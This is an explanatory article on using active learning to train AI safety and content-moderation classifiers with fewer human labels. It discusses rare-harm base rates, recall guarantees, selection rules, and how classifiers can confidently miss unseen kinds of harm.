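# Training safety classifiers on fewer human labels without missing more rare cases

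## What is at stake when a safety classifier is trained on fewer labels

A safety classifier is a program that classifies an input to a system, or an output from it, as dangerous or safe. Social networks use them to find posts that break their rules, and advertising companies use them to find forbidden ads. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, describes them as widespread in chat applications. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small model over conversations on its website to look for signs of suicidal thinking, so that the service can direct people to support. Other classifiers look for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most are probes, very small models that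 take the chatbot's internal activations as input, which takes far less computation than running a second large model on every request.

Most safety classifiers are trained to match labels, which are people's judgements of whether a message is harmful or harmless. Labels are slow and expensive to collect, and because harm is rare, people who read messages at random spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Active learning cuts the number of labels by letting the partly trained classifier help choose which messages people label next. Researchers disagree about whether this is safe. A classifier trained on fewer labels might miss more of the rare dangerous cases, and its developers might have no way of noticing.

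### Rare harm and the trouble with accuracy

The base rate is the share of all examples that are harmful, and it is usually tiny. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.07 to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity, and at 0.20 to 0.21% for violent and graphic content.

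It helps to fix one example with a base rate in that range. Take a pool (a stock of unlabelled examples) of 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, so that the base rate is 0.1%. Someone who labels 10,000 of them at random finds about 10 harmful ones. Now suppose that a classifier flags 10,000 messages and catches 950 of the harmful ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
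| Flagged | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,950 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 95% of harmful messages (its recall), but only 9.5% of the messages it flags are harmful (its precision). Such low precision is normal when harm is rare. OpenAI compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

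Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier sorts correctly, is close to useless here because it ranks a filter that flags nothing above the useful classifier in the table. The filter catches no harmful messages, but it sorts 999,000 of the million messages correctly, so it is 99.9% accurate. The classifier in the table sorts 990,900 correctly, which is 99.1%.

Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human annotators. Annotators and auditors could agree on almost every item while disagreeing badly about the harmful ones. For each category of harm, they switched to auditing ten items that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%. The second ten give some idea of recall, but only among items the model already scores as likely harmful.

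### What each kind of error costs

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* that when a filter on a language model misses an attack, the attack can reach the system behind the filter, while a false alarm mostly makes the system less useful. They conclude that developers should first set a limit on misses and only then let through as much harmless traffic as they can. In the moderation of online abuse, the two errors are closer in seriousness. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) note in *Is More Data Better?* that misses leave users exposed to abuse and false alarms restrict free expression.

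False alarms also annoy a lot of people. In June 2026 a reporter asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the question triggered a switch to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. When Kramár and colleagues tuned their classifiers, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. The volume of harmless traffic explains this choice. In the million-message pool, one percentage point of false alarms is 9,990 messages, and one percentage point of misses is 10. At that base rate, a single miss still counts roughly 100 times as much as a single false alarm, even with the tenfold weight.

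Most classifiers output a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system acts on every message that scores above a cut-off called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless messages. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports this trade-off for a prompt filter named Jev, tested at a range of thresholds, but its size depended heavily on the test. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, few prompts got an answer over a wide range of thresholds. On the harmful prompts in another set, XSTest, the share that got an answer rose substantially as the threshold became more permissive.

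A low false-alarm rate can therefore go with a poor catch. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, compared four dedicated guard models with general-purpose language models. All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, yet two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items. (The benchmark includes harms beyond those that the guards' documentation covers, so these figures are probably harsher than a test on home ground would be.)

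Lowering the threshold only helps with some misses. If the 50 missed messages in the example score just under the threshold, lowering it a little catches them but adds some false alarms. If they score near zero, only a threshold that flags almost everything would catch them. These confident misses, harmful examples that the classifier scores as clearly safe, are the main worry about training on fewer labels.

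### Why developers want fewer labels

The most obvious reason to use fewer labels is that labeling takes experts' time. Deciding whether an ad breaks a policy can take cultural knowledge and some thought. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports that even policy experts at Google Ads often find such cases ambiguous. For cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues had security specialists curate and label the prompts.

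Some of the old labels also become wrong each time a company rewrites its rules or a new type of unsafe ad appears. Krause and Chang say that in the worst case, the developers must retrain on a completely new data set. Developers can do that in days or weeks with a method that needs a few hundred labels, but a method that needs 100,000 might not be worth repeating.

Reading abuse for a living can also cause vicarious trauma in the people who label it, and Kirk and colleagues treat every label saved as exposure avoided. They caution that the examples a model is least sure about, which active learning often selects, may also be slower, harder or more upsetting for people to judge. Halving the number of labels may therefore reduce the time, effort and distress of labelling by less than half.

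### The active learning loop

The standard version starts from a large pool and runs in rounds.

1. People label a small seed set. It has to include some harmful examples, or the first classifier has nothing to learn from. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, point out that at a base rate of 1%, 1,000 random labels turn up about ten. In the million-message pool they would turn up one. So developers usually find their seeds with a keyword search or something like it, which tilts the seed set towards the kinds of harm that the keywords describe.
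2. The developers train a classifier on the labels they have.
3. The classifier scores the whole pool, or a large sample of it.
4. A selection rule picks a batch. The commonest rule is uncertainty sampling, which takes the examples on which the model is least sure. With two classes these are the ones that score closest to 0.5.
5. People label the batch, and the developers add it to the training set.
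6. The developers retrain the classifier and go back to step 3, until the money for labels runs out or the classifier does well enough on a separate set of labelled examples.

A common measure of uncertainty in step 4 is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the model's probability for class $k$. Entropy is highest when the model gives every class the same probability. A batch of the highest-entropy examples can contain many near-copies, so some selection rules also require the batch to be diverse.

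Markov and colleagues ran the loop on OpenAI's own traffic. They started with 6,000 labelled examples of public data. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production samples and sent about 2,000 to annotators. They selected a mix of random samples, samples that scored above a threshold for some category of harm, and samples that scored near 0.5. The random samples kept part of the training data representative of real traffic.

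The MIT lecture *Growing or Compressing Datasets* uses a toy case to show why choosing examples this way can help. All the examples lie on a line, with one class to the left of a boundary and the other to the right. Labelling the example nearest to the current guess at the boundary is then a binary search, which finds the boundary in about six rounds, while random labelling takes close to 100.

A cluster of harmful messages may lie far inside the region that the classifier scores as safe, and a rule that selects only messages near the boundary will not sample it. Silcock and Löwe describe how this can perpetuate itself. If the seed set lacks some kind of harm, the first classifier gives that kind low scores, the selection rule passes over it, and each later classifier has the same gap.

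### Three uses of labels

Developers need labels to train a classifier, to set its threshold and to test it, and they should use a separate set for each. A classifier will look better on the examples used to train it or set its threshold than on new ones. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between training, validation (where they set thresholds) and test data. Jawad and colleagues likewise split their labels into one part for generating candidate filters, one for certifying and choosing among them, and one for the final test.

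Most reported savings are in training labels. Kirk and colleagues found that a few hundred well-chosen labels could nearly match training on 20,000, but that total left out the 5,000 labelled test examples, which came from existing datasets. A company with a new policy would have to pay for a test set like that. Markov and colleagues needed one and held about 5,500 production samples for validation, nearly as many as the roughly 6,000 their loop selected over three rounds. Even that is not many for the rarest categories. At their reported base rate of 0.04% for self-harm, a purely random draw of 5,500 prompts would contain about two cases.

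Krause and Chang include evaluation labels in their count. On the simpler of two tasks, they used about 400 expert labels for training and about 250 for evaluation. Both sets came from the same collection of confusing cases, which the method had picked from near the decision boundary. About 40% of these cases were harmful, compared with under 1% of real traffic. Such a set is reasonable for checking whether the model agrees with experts on hard cases. It can't be used to measure how much harm the model misses across all traffic, because harmful cases that the model confidently classifies as safe are unlikely to be in the set.

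Testing is also a recurring expense. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), from Pinterest, tracks the share of views that goes to violating content each day. According to the paper, frequent studies of this kind have been slow because violations are rare and human labels are expensive.

### The parts of a safety guarantee

"Our classifier catches 95% of harmful messages" is an estimate. A safety guarantee is a stronger statement and has four parts: a measure, a level, a confidence and a source of inputs. Jawad and colleagues write theirs in terms of the missed-attack rate $R$, the probability that the filter passes an input given that the input is malicious, which is one minus recall. They require

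$$\Pr(R \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest miss rate that the developer will accept and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For the million-message pool a guarantee might read: recall is at least 90%, with 95% confidence, for messages drawn at random from this pool. The level sits below the classifier's true recall of 95% because a finite sample always leaves some doubt.

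Recall has to be measured against human judgement, but published figures often measure something else. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that a system in which Claude assesses its own conversations finds 78% of those that a heavier classifier flags. That figure leaves out any harm that both systems miss. Overall recall can also hide a total failure on one kind of harm. If 40 of the 1,000 harmful messages are threats in some dialect, the classifier could miss every one of them and still reach 95% recall. A classifier can also meet a guarantee on recall alone by flagging everything, so Jawad and colleagues pair the guarantee with the share of harmless inputs that get through.

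The confidence refers to the procedure, meaning that if developers repeated it many times with fresh labels, they would approve a filter that breaks the limit in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the repetitions. This holds only if the labelled examples are a random sample from the stated source, which rules out a batch that a classifier picked as informative. A guarantee for last month's messages also does not cover next month's if users or attackers have changed what they write.

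### Four views

The most optimistic view is that carefully choosing which examples to label saves effort and also finds more of the rare cases, because the classifier's scores direct people to parts of the pool that random sampling would rarely reach. Other researchers hold that the scores mostly lead to kinds of harm already in the training set, so people have to search for the rest. A third group would have large language models supply most of the labels and leave people to judge the cases the models find hard. A fourth view is that a guarantee requires its own labels, and about the same number of them however few were used for training.

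## The view that well-chosen labels save effort and find more rare cases

Supporters of active learning argue that labeling examples at random wastes most of the effort. A classifier that already handles recipe requests correctly learns almost nothing from another thousand of them, while a few messages close to the line between harmful and harmless can improve it a lot.

### How few labels a boundary can need

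Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* sets out the exact mathematics for the toy case of examples on a line. Harmless examples are on the left and harmful ones on the right, and the task is to find a cut-off that puts less than a share $\varepsilon$ of all examples on the wrong side.

If people label $n$ random examples, the true cut-off lies somewhere between the last harmless one and the first harmful one, and that gap holds on the order of $1/n$ of the data. Getting the error below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels. An active learner draws the same $1/\varepsilon$ examples but leaves them unlabelled, puts them in order and asks for the label of the middle one. If that one is harmless, the boundary is further right and half the candidates drop out. Each further label halves what remains, so the search takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$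 labels. For an error of 0.1%, random labelling takes about 1,000 labels, and binary search takes

$$\log_2(1/0.001) = \log_2 1000 \approx 10.$$

An error of 0.1% is useless when only 0.1% of messages are harmful, because a filter that flags nothing achieves it. To catch 95% of the harmful messages in the million-message pool, the filter can miss at most 50, an error of 0.005%. Reaching that error takes on the order of 20,000 labels with random labelling, twenty times as many as before. Active learning by binary search takes about 14, only four more than before.

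The calculation assumes that the labels are perfect, that harmful examples all fall at one end of a line, and that a cut-off separates the classes exactly. Dasgupta cites a similar saving in many dimensions, for data spread evenly over a sphere and split by a flat boundary through its centre. But that boundary puts half the data on each side, and the saving can disappear when one side is small.

Dasgupta shows why with examples arranged on a line, where the harmful ones fill a short stretch somewhere in the middle. Binary search for the two ends can't start until somebody labels an example inside the stretch, because a harmless label gives very little information about where the harmful examples are. If the stretch holds a share $p$ of the data, random labelling takes about $1/p$ labels to hit it. At a base rate of 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 labels to find one harmful message, then about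 30 to locate both ends to the accuracy above.

The theory therefore supports active learning most strongly once developers have at least one example of each kind of harm. The keyword searches that usually supply those are much cheaper than 1,000 random labels. (Kinds of harm that no seed covers are the main objection to this view.)

### More harmful examples for the same labour

Markov and colleagues measured the effect on real traffic in 2022, while building OpenAI's moderation system. They drew random, high-scoring and uncertain samples in three parallel streams, pooled them, and reweighted them by metadata in proportion to the square root of each group's size. A group with 100 times as many samples as another got only ten times the weight, which kept the largest groups from dominating.

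To test this, Markov and colleagues ran their three-round loop twice from the same starting labels, once choosing samples with the three streams and once choosing them at random. The table gives the share of the chosen samples in each category. A sample can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Random selection | Active selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
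| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

At these shares, roughly 6,000 labels over three rounds would include about two examples of threatening hate under random selection, too few for a classifier to learn much about threats, and about 40 under active selection.

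Selecting samples with high scores in one of the streams will almost always raise the share of harmful samples. The better evidence is that active selection improved the classifier more in every category, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Markov and colleagues report an improvement of up to tenfold for rare categories. That figure is probably noisy, since a random sample the size of their validation set would contain only about two cases of threatening hate.

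The experiment also did not test the streams separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from uncertain samples and how much from high-scoring ones. After several rounds of active learning, some subcategories still had very few harmful examples, so the team used a language model to write more.

Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, separated uncertain from high-scoring examples in a search for rare classes of image. Each search began with one image of the class and five others. A simulated user then labelled 250 images over 25 rounds of ten. After each round, they retrained a simple classifier on features from a large pretrained vision model. On a dataset whose classes made up 1% of the images on average, random selection found 3.6% of the images in the class, while uncertainty sampling found 61%.

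A search could find many images of one kind and still miss other kinds, so Zaher and colleagues also measured variety. They grouped the images of each class into 32 clusters by appearance and counted the clusters in which the search had found at least one image. Random selection reached 11% of the clusters, uncertainty sampling 90%, and picking the highest-scoring images 88%. High-scoring images were mostly in the class, but many were near-copies of each other.

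Their own rule is a compromise between the two. It takes the images scoring above 0.5 that are closest to 0.5 and, if these run out, the highest-scoring images below 0.5. This reached 95% of the clusters, and on two of the three datasets more than 80% of the images it showed the user belonged to the class. On the third, a set of plant photographs where the median class made up 0.01% of the images, its advantage over plain uncertainty sampling almost disappeared (68.4% of clusters against 67.8%).

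These are large gains at realistic base rates, but they come from about the easiest kind of class for this method. A good vision model represents photographs of one species similarly, so the class forms a compact region. Self-harm or incitement may be harder because it can take forms that have few words in common.

### Why the gain grows as harm gets rarer

In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale varied the base rate of abuse. They took two sets of text that people had already labelled, Wikipedia editors' comments for personal attacks and tweets for abuse or hate speech, and cut each down to pools of 20,000 items with 50%, 10% or 5% abuse. They revealed each label only after the program had selected that item. Each run started with 20 examples from a keyword search and added batches of 50, up to 2,000 labels.

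Kirk and colleagues scored the classifiers by macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the macro version averages the F1 for abuse with the F1 for harmless text. They counted how many labels uncertainty sampling needed to pass 90% of the score from training on all 20,000. These are the results for DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model:

| Pool | F1 with all 20,000 labels | Best F1 with up to 2,000 chosen labels | Labels to reach 90% of full-data F1 |
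|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 50% abuse | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 10% abuse | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 5% abuse | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |
| Tweets, 50% abuse | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 |
| Tweets, 10% abuse | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 |
| Tweets, 5% abuse | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 |

Uncertainty sampling beat random selection in all the pools, and by more when abuse was rarer. Kirk and colleagues tracked the make-up of the training set to explain this. In a pool with 5% abuse, 200 random labels include about ten abusive items, and the proportion stays at 5% however many more items people label. Uncertainty sampling picks items that score near 0.5, which are a much more even mixture, so it moves the training set towards half abuse and half harmless text. In a pool that is half abusive, random selection also gives that balance. Balance is probably also why 2,000 chosen labels beat all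 20,000 by about five points on the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse.

A pretrained language model learns this task quickly even from random examples, which accounts for most of the 99% saving in going from 20,000 labels to a few hundred. On the Wikipedia pools with 10% and 5% abuse, uncertainty sampling saved a further 150 labels in one pool and 100 in the other. (Kirk and colleagues give these figures twice, with the two pools swapped.) Either way, random selection needed between 270 and 370 labels, and uncertainty sampling cut that by roughly a third to a half.

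The 90% target is also low. In a pool with 5% abuse, a filter that flags nothing has a macro-F1 of 0.49 because it scores so well on harmless text. The target for the Wikipedia pool was 0.73, which corresponds to an F1 of only about 0.48 for abuse if the F1 for harmless text was about 0.98. A company that wanted high recall would need more than 220 labels, though the 2,000-label scores suggest that active learning keeps its advantage with more labels.

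When Kirk and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia comments and tested them on tweets, or the reverse, the lead of uncertainty sampling over random selection grew, so the models did not seem to be memorising quirks of one site. They warn that most of the abuse in both datasets is explicit, and that explicit abuse may be easier to learn from a few examples than hints and coded language.

A base rate of 5% is still far above the fractions of a percent that OpenAI and Meta report. Silcock and Löwe tested rates as low as about 1%, comparing eight active learning strategies with random selection at 1,100 labels. On news articles, with seeds drawn fairly from the whole target class, random selection reached an F1 of 0.52 and most of the strategies reached 0.63 to 0.70. On hate speech against religious groups, uncertainty sampling reached only 0.05, compared with 0.13 for random selection.

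The most likely reason for the contrast is the quality of the classifier that chooses which documents to label. In runs with narrower seeds, Silcock and Löwe checked the documents that the classifier assigned to the target class. They found that 50 to 60% of these documents belonged there in the news data, but only about 10% did in the hate speech data. A rule that relies on the classifier's scores can't be expected to help much when the scores are that poor. Silcock and Löwe's best strategy on hate speech, with an F1 of 0.19, was discriminative active learning, which selects documents unlike those already labelled and does not use the predicted probabilities. The same strategy did no better than random selection in Zaher and colleagues' image searches, so developers can't rely on one rule everywhere.

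Results from 2026 on other kinds of data mostly favour active learning. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten imbalanced text and image tasks, with people labelling 10% or 20% of the pool. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average recall across classes, which counts a rare class as much as a common one. Uncertainty sampling scored higher than random selection on new data in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Its lead was almost ten points on medical images with 10% labelled, and close to zero on an image task with 100 classes, where every ordinary strategy scored below 10%.

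Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that uses a foundation model, a large model pretrained on general data. The method multiplies the foundation model's probabilities by those of the small classifier being trained, then sends people the cases where the combined prediction is uncertain. The foundation model labels the rest. They report that this method needs half as many labels as the best ordinary strategy, but the saving does not hold on every task. On one version of a news-topic task with 10% of the data labelled, the new method scored 68.2%, while the best ordinary strategy scored 76.4%.

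In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026) controlled the class imbalance directly in a task where the model marks which pixels of an image belong to a target. Selection by entropy usually beat random selection and otherwise matched it, even with very high imbalance. It became less efficient when they also made the class proportions differ strongly between datasets.

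### Fewer labels from better labellers

Google's work on ads, which Krause and Chang described in 2025, has the most dramatic figures. The selection method is also different, since it looks for places where the model's own labels seem inconsistent:

1. A general language model gets a prompt that describes the problem, for example clickbait, and labels a very large set of ads.
2. A clustering program groups the ads labelled clickbait, and separately the ads labelled benign.
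3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program finds pairs of ads that are close neighbours but have opposite labels. Either the model has made a mistake or the true boundary runs between them.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the program favours pairs that cover a larger part of the data.
5. The developers use some of the expert labels to fine-tune the model and the others to evaluate it, and then repeat the process.

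The clustering spreads the labels out along the boundary. Plain uncertainty sampling might spend a whole batch on one ambiguous type of ad.

Krause and Chang compared this with the usual approach of fine-tuning on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The new process used 250 to 450 expert labels for training. They tried two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, on a simpler and a harder task. They measured success by Cohen's kappa, which is agreement beyond what chance would produce:

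$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "clickbait". A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
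| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, chosen expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, chosen expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The smaller model barely improved, but it achieved the same result with under 1% of the labels. The larger model improved by 55 to 65%. All the models stopped improving well below the level of agreement between experts.

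Krause and Chang changed both which ads people labelled and who labelled them. The crowd workers agreed only moderately with experts on the difficult ads, so their labels would have limited a model however the ads were chosen. To isolate the effect of selection, Google would have needed experts to label a few hundred random ads as well. Active learning would probably do better in that comparison, though by an unknown amount, because at a base rate under 1% a random set of 400 ads would contain fewer than four harmful ones on average.

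Krause and Chang report that, in their experience, labels need a kappa above 0.8 for the method to beat crowdsourced data reliably. Mistakes do more damage in a set of 400 labels than in a set of 100,000, and the method is designed to pick cases that people get wrong. The 0.8 threshold looks like a rule of thumb, because the larger model still improved on the harder task, where the experts reached only 0.78.

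Krause and Chang reported kappa instead of precision and recall because those two measures require a true answer, and experts disagree about ambiguous ads. That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves out recall, which matters most for safety, and models with the same kappa can have very different recall. Suppose experts consider 40 of 100 ads harmful. A model that catches 24 of the 40 (60% recall) and wrongly flags 4 harmless ads has a kappa of 0.56. So does a model that catches 38 (95% recall) and wrongly flags 21. The improvement from 0.36 to 0.56 therefore shows that the larger model came closer to the experts' judgement on hard cases, but not whether it missed fewer harmful ads.

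### Rare objects on the road

Self-driving cars present a similar problem. They record far more data than people can label, and dangerous situations are rare in it. By one estimate, even an experienced annotator takes about 114 seconds to draw one three-dimensional box around an object.

Greer, Antoniussen and colleagues (2024), in *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning*, trained a detector on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes. Cars make up 42% of its objects, and bicycles and motorcycles about 1% each. They started with 10% of the scenes and added about 5% per round, chosen either at random or by entropy, until they had 35%. Entropy selection did better in 26 of 35 comparisons across rounds and measures. Its final average precision was 0.468, compared with 0.447 for random selection. The gap between the best and worst classes also narrowed, and most of the classes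 that did worst under random selection did better with entropy selection.

With 35% of the scenes labelled, the set chosen by entropy contained 24% fewer cars than the randomly chosen set, but 28% more trailers and 8% more motorcycles. It also contained slightly fewer bicycles and 8% fewer construction vehicles, though the detector trained on it still did better on construction vehicles. It had 11% fewer boxes in total, so the better detector also took less labelling work.

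This effect is milder than the one in OpenAI's traffic, where selection multiplied the rarest category by 22. A driving scene contains many objects, so choosing a scene for its one motorcycle also brings in many cars. Greer and colleagues ran each method only once, and they say repeated runs would be more reliable. They also cite an earlier nuScenes study that measured the budget partly by the number of objects, in which entropy selection appeared to do worse than random selection. The result may depend on whether a team measures its budget in scenes or objects.

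Other studies of physical hazards report similar savings but don't establish how much comes from choosing which samples to label. In *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a driving model came close to its full performance with 30% of the nuScenes training data. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) reports using 65 to 73% fewer labels to recognise safety violations on construction sites and in warehouses, compared with labelling about 4,000 samples for each setting. Because the baseline is the full set of labels, a random subset might also have achieved a good part of that saving, as the Wikipedia experiments showed.

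*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compared six ways of favouring critical moments in training data with uniform random sampling, and measured crashes directly. It trained a driving policy on recorded data in simulation. All six methods greatly reduced collisions and driving off the road. Methods based on the model's uncertainty, or on how rare the human driver's action was, improved safety more than hand-written rules. The experiment selected data to train on, not data to label, but it supports the idea that a model's own uncertainty is a decent guide to dangerous situations.

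### Choosing by severity

Uncertainty sampling treats all mistakes as equally bad. In OpenAI's experiment, about a quarter of the chosen samples contained sexual content and 0.67% contained threatening hate. A team that worries more about threatening hate than about sexual content might want a different mixture.

Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, propose a way to build severity into the selection, with traffic lights as their example. While labelling an image, the annotator also judges how bad an accident could result if the car misread the light: negligible, light, severe or fatal. If the answer is anything above negligible, the annotator lists factors that make a misreading likelier, such as bad weather or an obstructed camera. The criticality score of the image is

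$$\Big(\sum_{k} f_k e_k\Big)\, s,$$

where $f_k$ is 1 if factor $k$ is present and 0 otherwise, $e_k$ is a weight that a safety expert has set for that factor, and $s$ is the severity. A small secondary model learns to predict severity for images that nobody has labelled. The selection rule then averages criticality with uncertainty, with how different the image is from earlier training data, and with how ambiguous a person would find it.

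Rajendran and colleagues also propose giving each test image a safety level from 1 to 4 and weighting it in proportion to that level when measuring accuracy. If nine images have level 1 and one has level 4, a model that gets only the level 4 image wrong has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a safety-weighted accuracy of 9/13, or 69%.

This suits safety classifiers in principle, because a missed bomb threat should count for more than a missed insult. But the 2022 paper describes a planned experiment and has no results. The extra questions also make each label take longer, so a fair trial would give every selection rule the same amount of annotator time rather than the same number of labels.

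## The view that people must search for the dangers a model does not suspect

Most of the selection rules described so far depend on the classifier's scores, so they pass over harmful messages that score near zero. Some researchers conclude that people must search for harmful examples by using search engines, drawing on their knowledge of the subject or trying to fool the classifier.

### How a learner settles on the wrong cut-off

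*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a small example in which uncertainty sampling never recovers from a bad start. The data lie in four groups on a line, and the learner must choose one cut-off and flag everything to its right.

| Group, from left to right | Share of data | True label | Cut-off in the middle of the third group | Cut-off between the first and second groups |
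|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Harmless | Correct | Correct |
| Second | 5% | Harmful | Missed | Correct |
| Third, left half | 2.5% | Harmless | Correct | False alarms |
| Third, right half | 2.5% | Harmful | Correct | Correct |
| Fourth | 45% | Harmful | Correct | Correct |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner starts with a few random labels. Ten labels have about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of all coming from the two large groups. In that case, they show only that the far left is harmless and the far right is harmful, so the first cut-off falls about halfway between them, inside the third group. Uncertainty sampling then selects the nearest example to the cut-off, also in the third group, for people to label. That label shifts the cut-off only slightly, so the next example comes from the third group too. However many labels people supply, the cut-off ends up in the middle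 of that group, with an error of 5%, although 2.5% was attainable.

Random labelling would not get stuck like this, because one label in 20 would come from the second group. After enough of those labels, the better cut-off would fit the labels best.

For a safety classifier, the difference is larger than it appears from the error rates. Harmful examples make up 52.5% of this data, and the learner misses 9.5% of them, all from the second group, which it treats as safe. The better cut-off misses none but flags about 5% of the harmless examples. A more flexible classifier could get all four groups right, but only after someone labelled an example from the second group, and under uncertainty sampling nobody has a reason to label one.

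A starting sample misses far more when the harm is rare. Suppose 40 of the million messages in the running example are threats in some dialect. A random sample of 1,000 messages has a 96% chance of containing none of them.

In Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy, the model still selects which examples people label, but the sampling starts across all the data. A program sorts the unlabelled data into a tree of clusters, and people label random examples from the top cluster. When the labels show that a cluster is mixed, the program splits it, then draws fewer examples from the parts that look pure and more from the parts that still look mixed. If the data fall into $m$ nearly pure clusters, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to $m$.

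Dasgupta and Hsu also describe a case where this rule goes wrong. Half the data is in cluster A, where 5% of the examples have the minority label, and half is in cluster B, which is evenly split between the two labels. The rule sends ten times as many labels to B as to A. If B cannot be split into purer parts, those labels achieve nothing, while the 5% in A might have been easy to separate. Dasgupta and Hsu can accept this because B causes most of the total error. A safety team might not accept it if B is full of borderline rudeness and the 5% in A are bomb threats.

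### What it costs to find a small region

Dasgupta's example of a short harmful stretch on a line shows why no cleverer selection rule solves the problem. The line divides into $1/\varepsilon$ pieces that each hold a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, and the harmful stretch could be any one of them, or there may be none. A harmless label rules out only the piece it came from and gives the learner no information about which of the others is more likely to be harmful. In the worst case, the learner therefore needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, which is no better than random labelling.

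For the 40 threats, $\varepsilon$ is 0.004% and there are 25,000 pieces. Checking them one at a time would take 12,500 labels on average. Once someone supplies one threat, binary search needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ more labels, which is about 40 here.

Real messages do not lie on a line, and finding one threat will not reveal all the others as neatly as it does here. But a person who knows what to search for can probably still find a first example with far less effort than a model that selects from a pool.

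### An algorithm that asks people to search

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, turned this into an algorithm that can ask a person either to label a given example, as usual, or to find an example that the system gets wrong. Their example is a hate speech filter. A web search easily finds hate speech, but a random batch of text probably contains none.

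A counterexample is worth searching for when *every* classifier still under consideration gets it wrong, because it proves that all of them are too simple. Ordinary counterexamples are less useful. If a filter has roughly the right boundary and somebody reports a message just on the wrong side of it, the correction moves the boundary slightly and gives no information about anything else. In the lecture *Active Learning*, Langford, a co-author of the 2016 paper, answers "No!" to the question of whether searching for ordinary counterexamples helps.

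The algorithm uses sets of classifiers of growing complexity. On the line, the first set contains only the classifier that flags nothing, the second contains those that flag one stretch, the third contains those that flag up to two, and so on.

1. The system asks a person for an example that every remaining classifier in the current set gets wrong. At the start any harmful message will do, so the first search is the same as finding a seed.
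2. If the person finds one, the system adds it to the labels and moves up to the simplest set that can fit all of them.
3. If the person finds nothing, the system halves the error that it tolerates, or stops if that error is already at or below the target $\varepsilon$.
4. The system runs ordinary active learning within the current set, asking for labels only where the remaining classifiers disagree, until it meets the tolerated error. Then it goes back to step 1.

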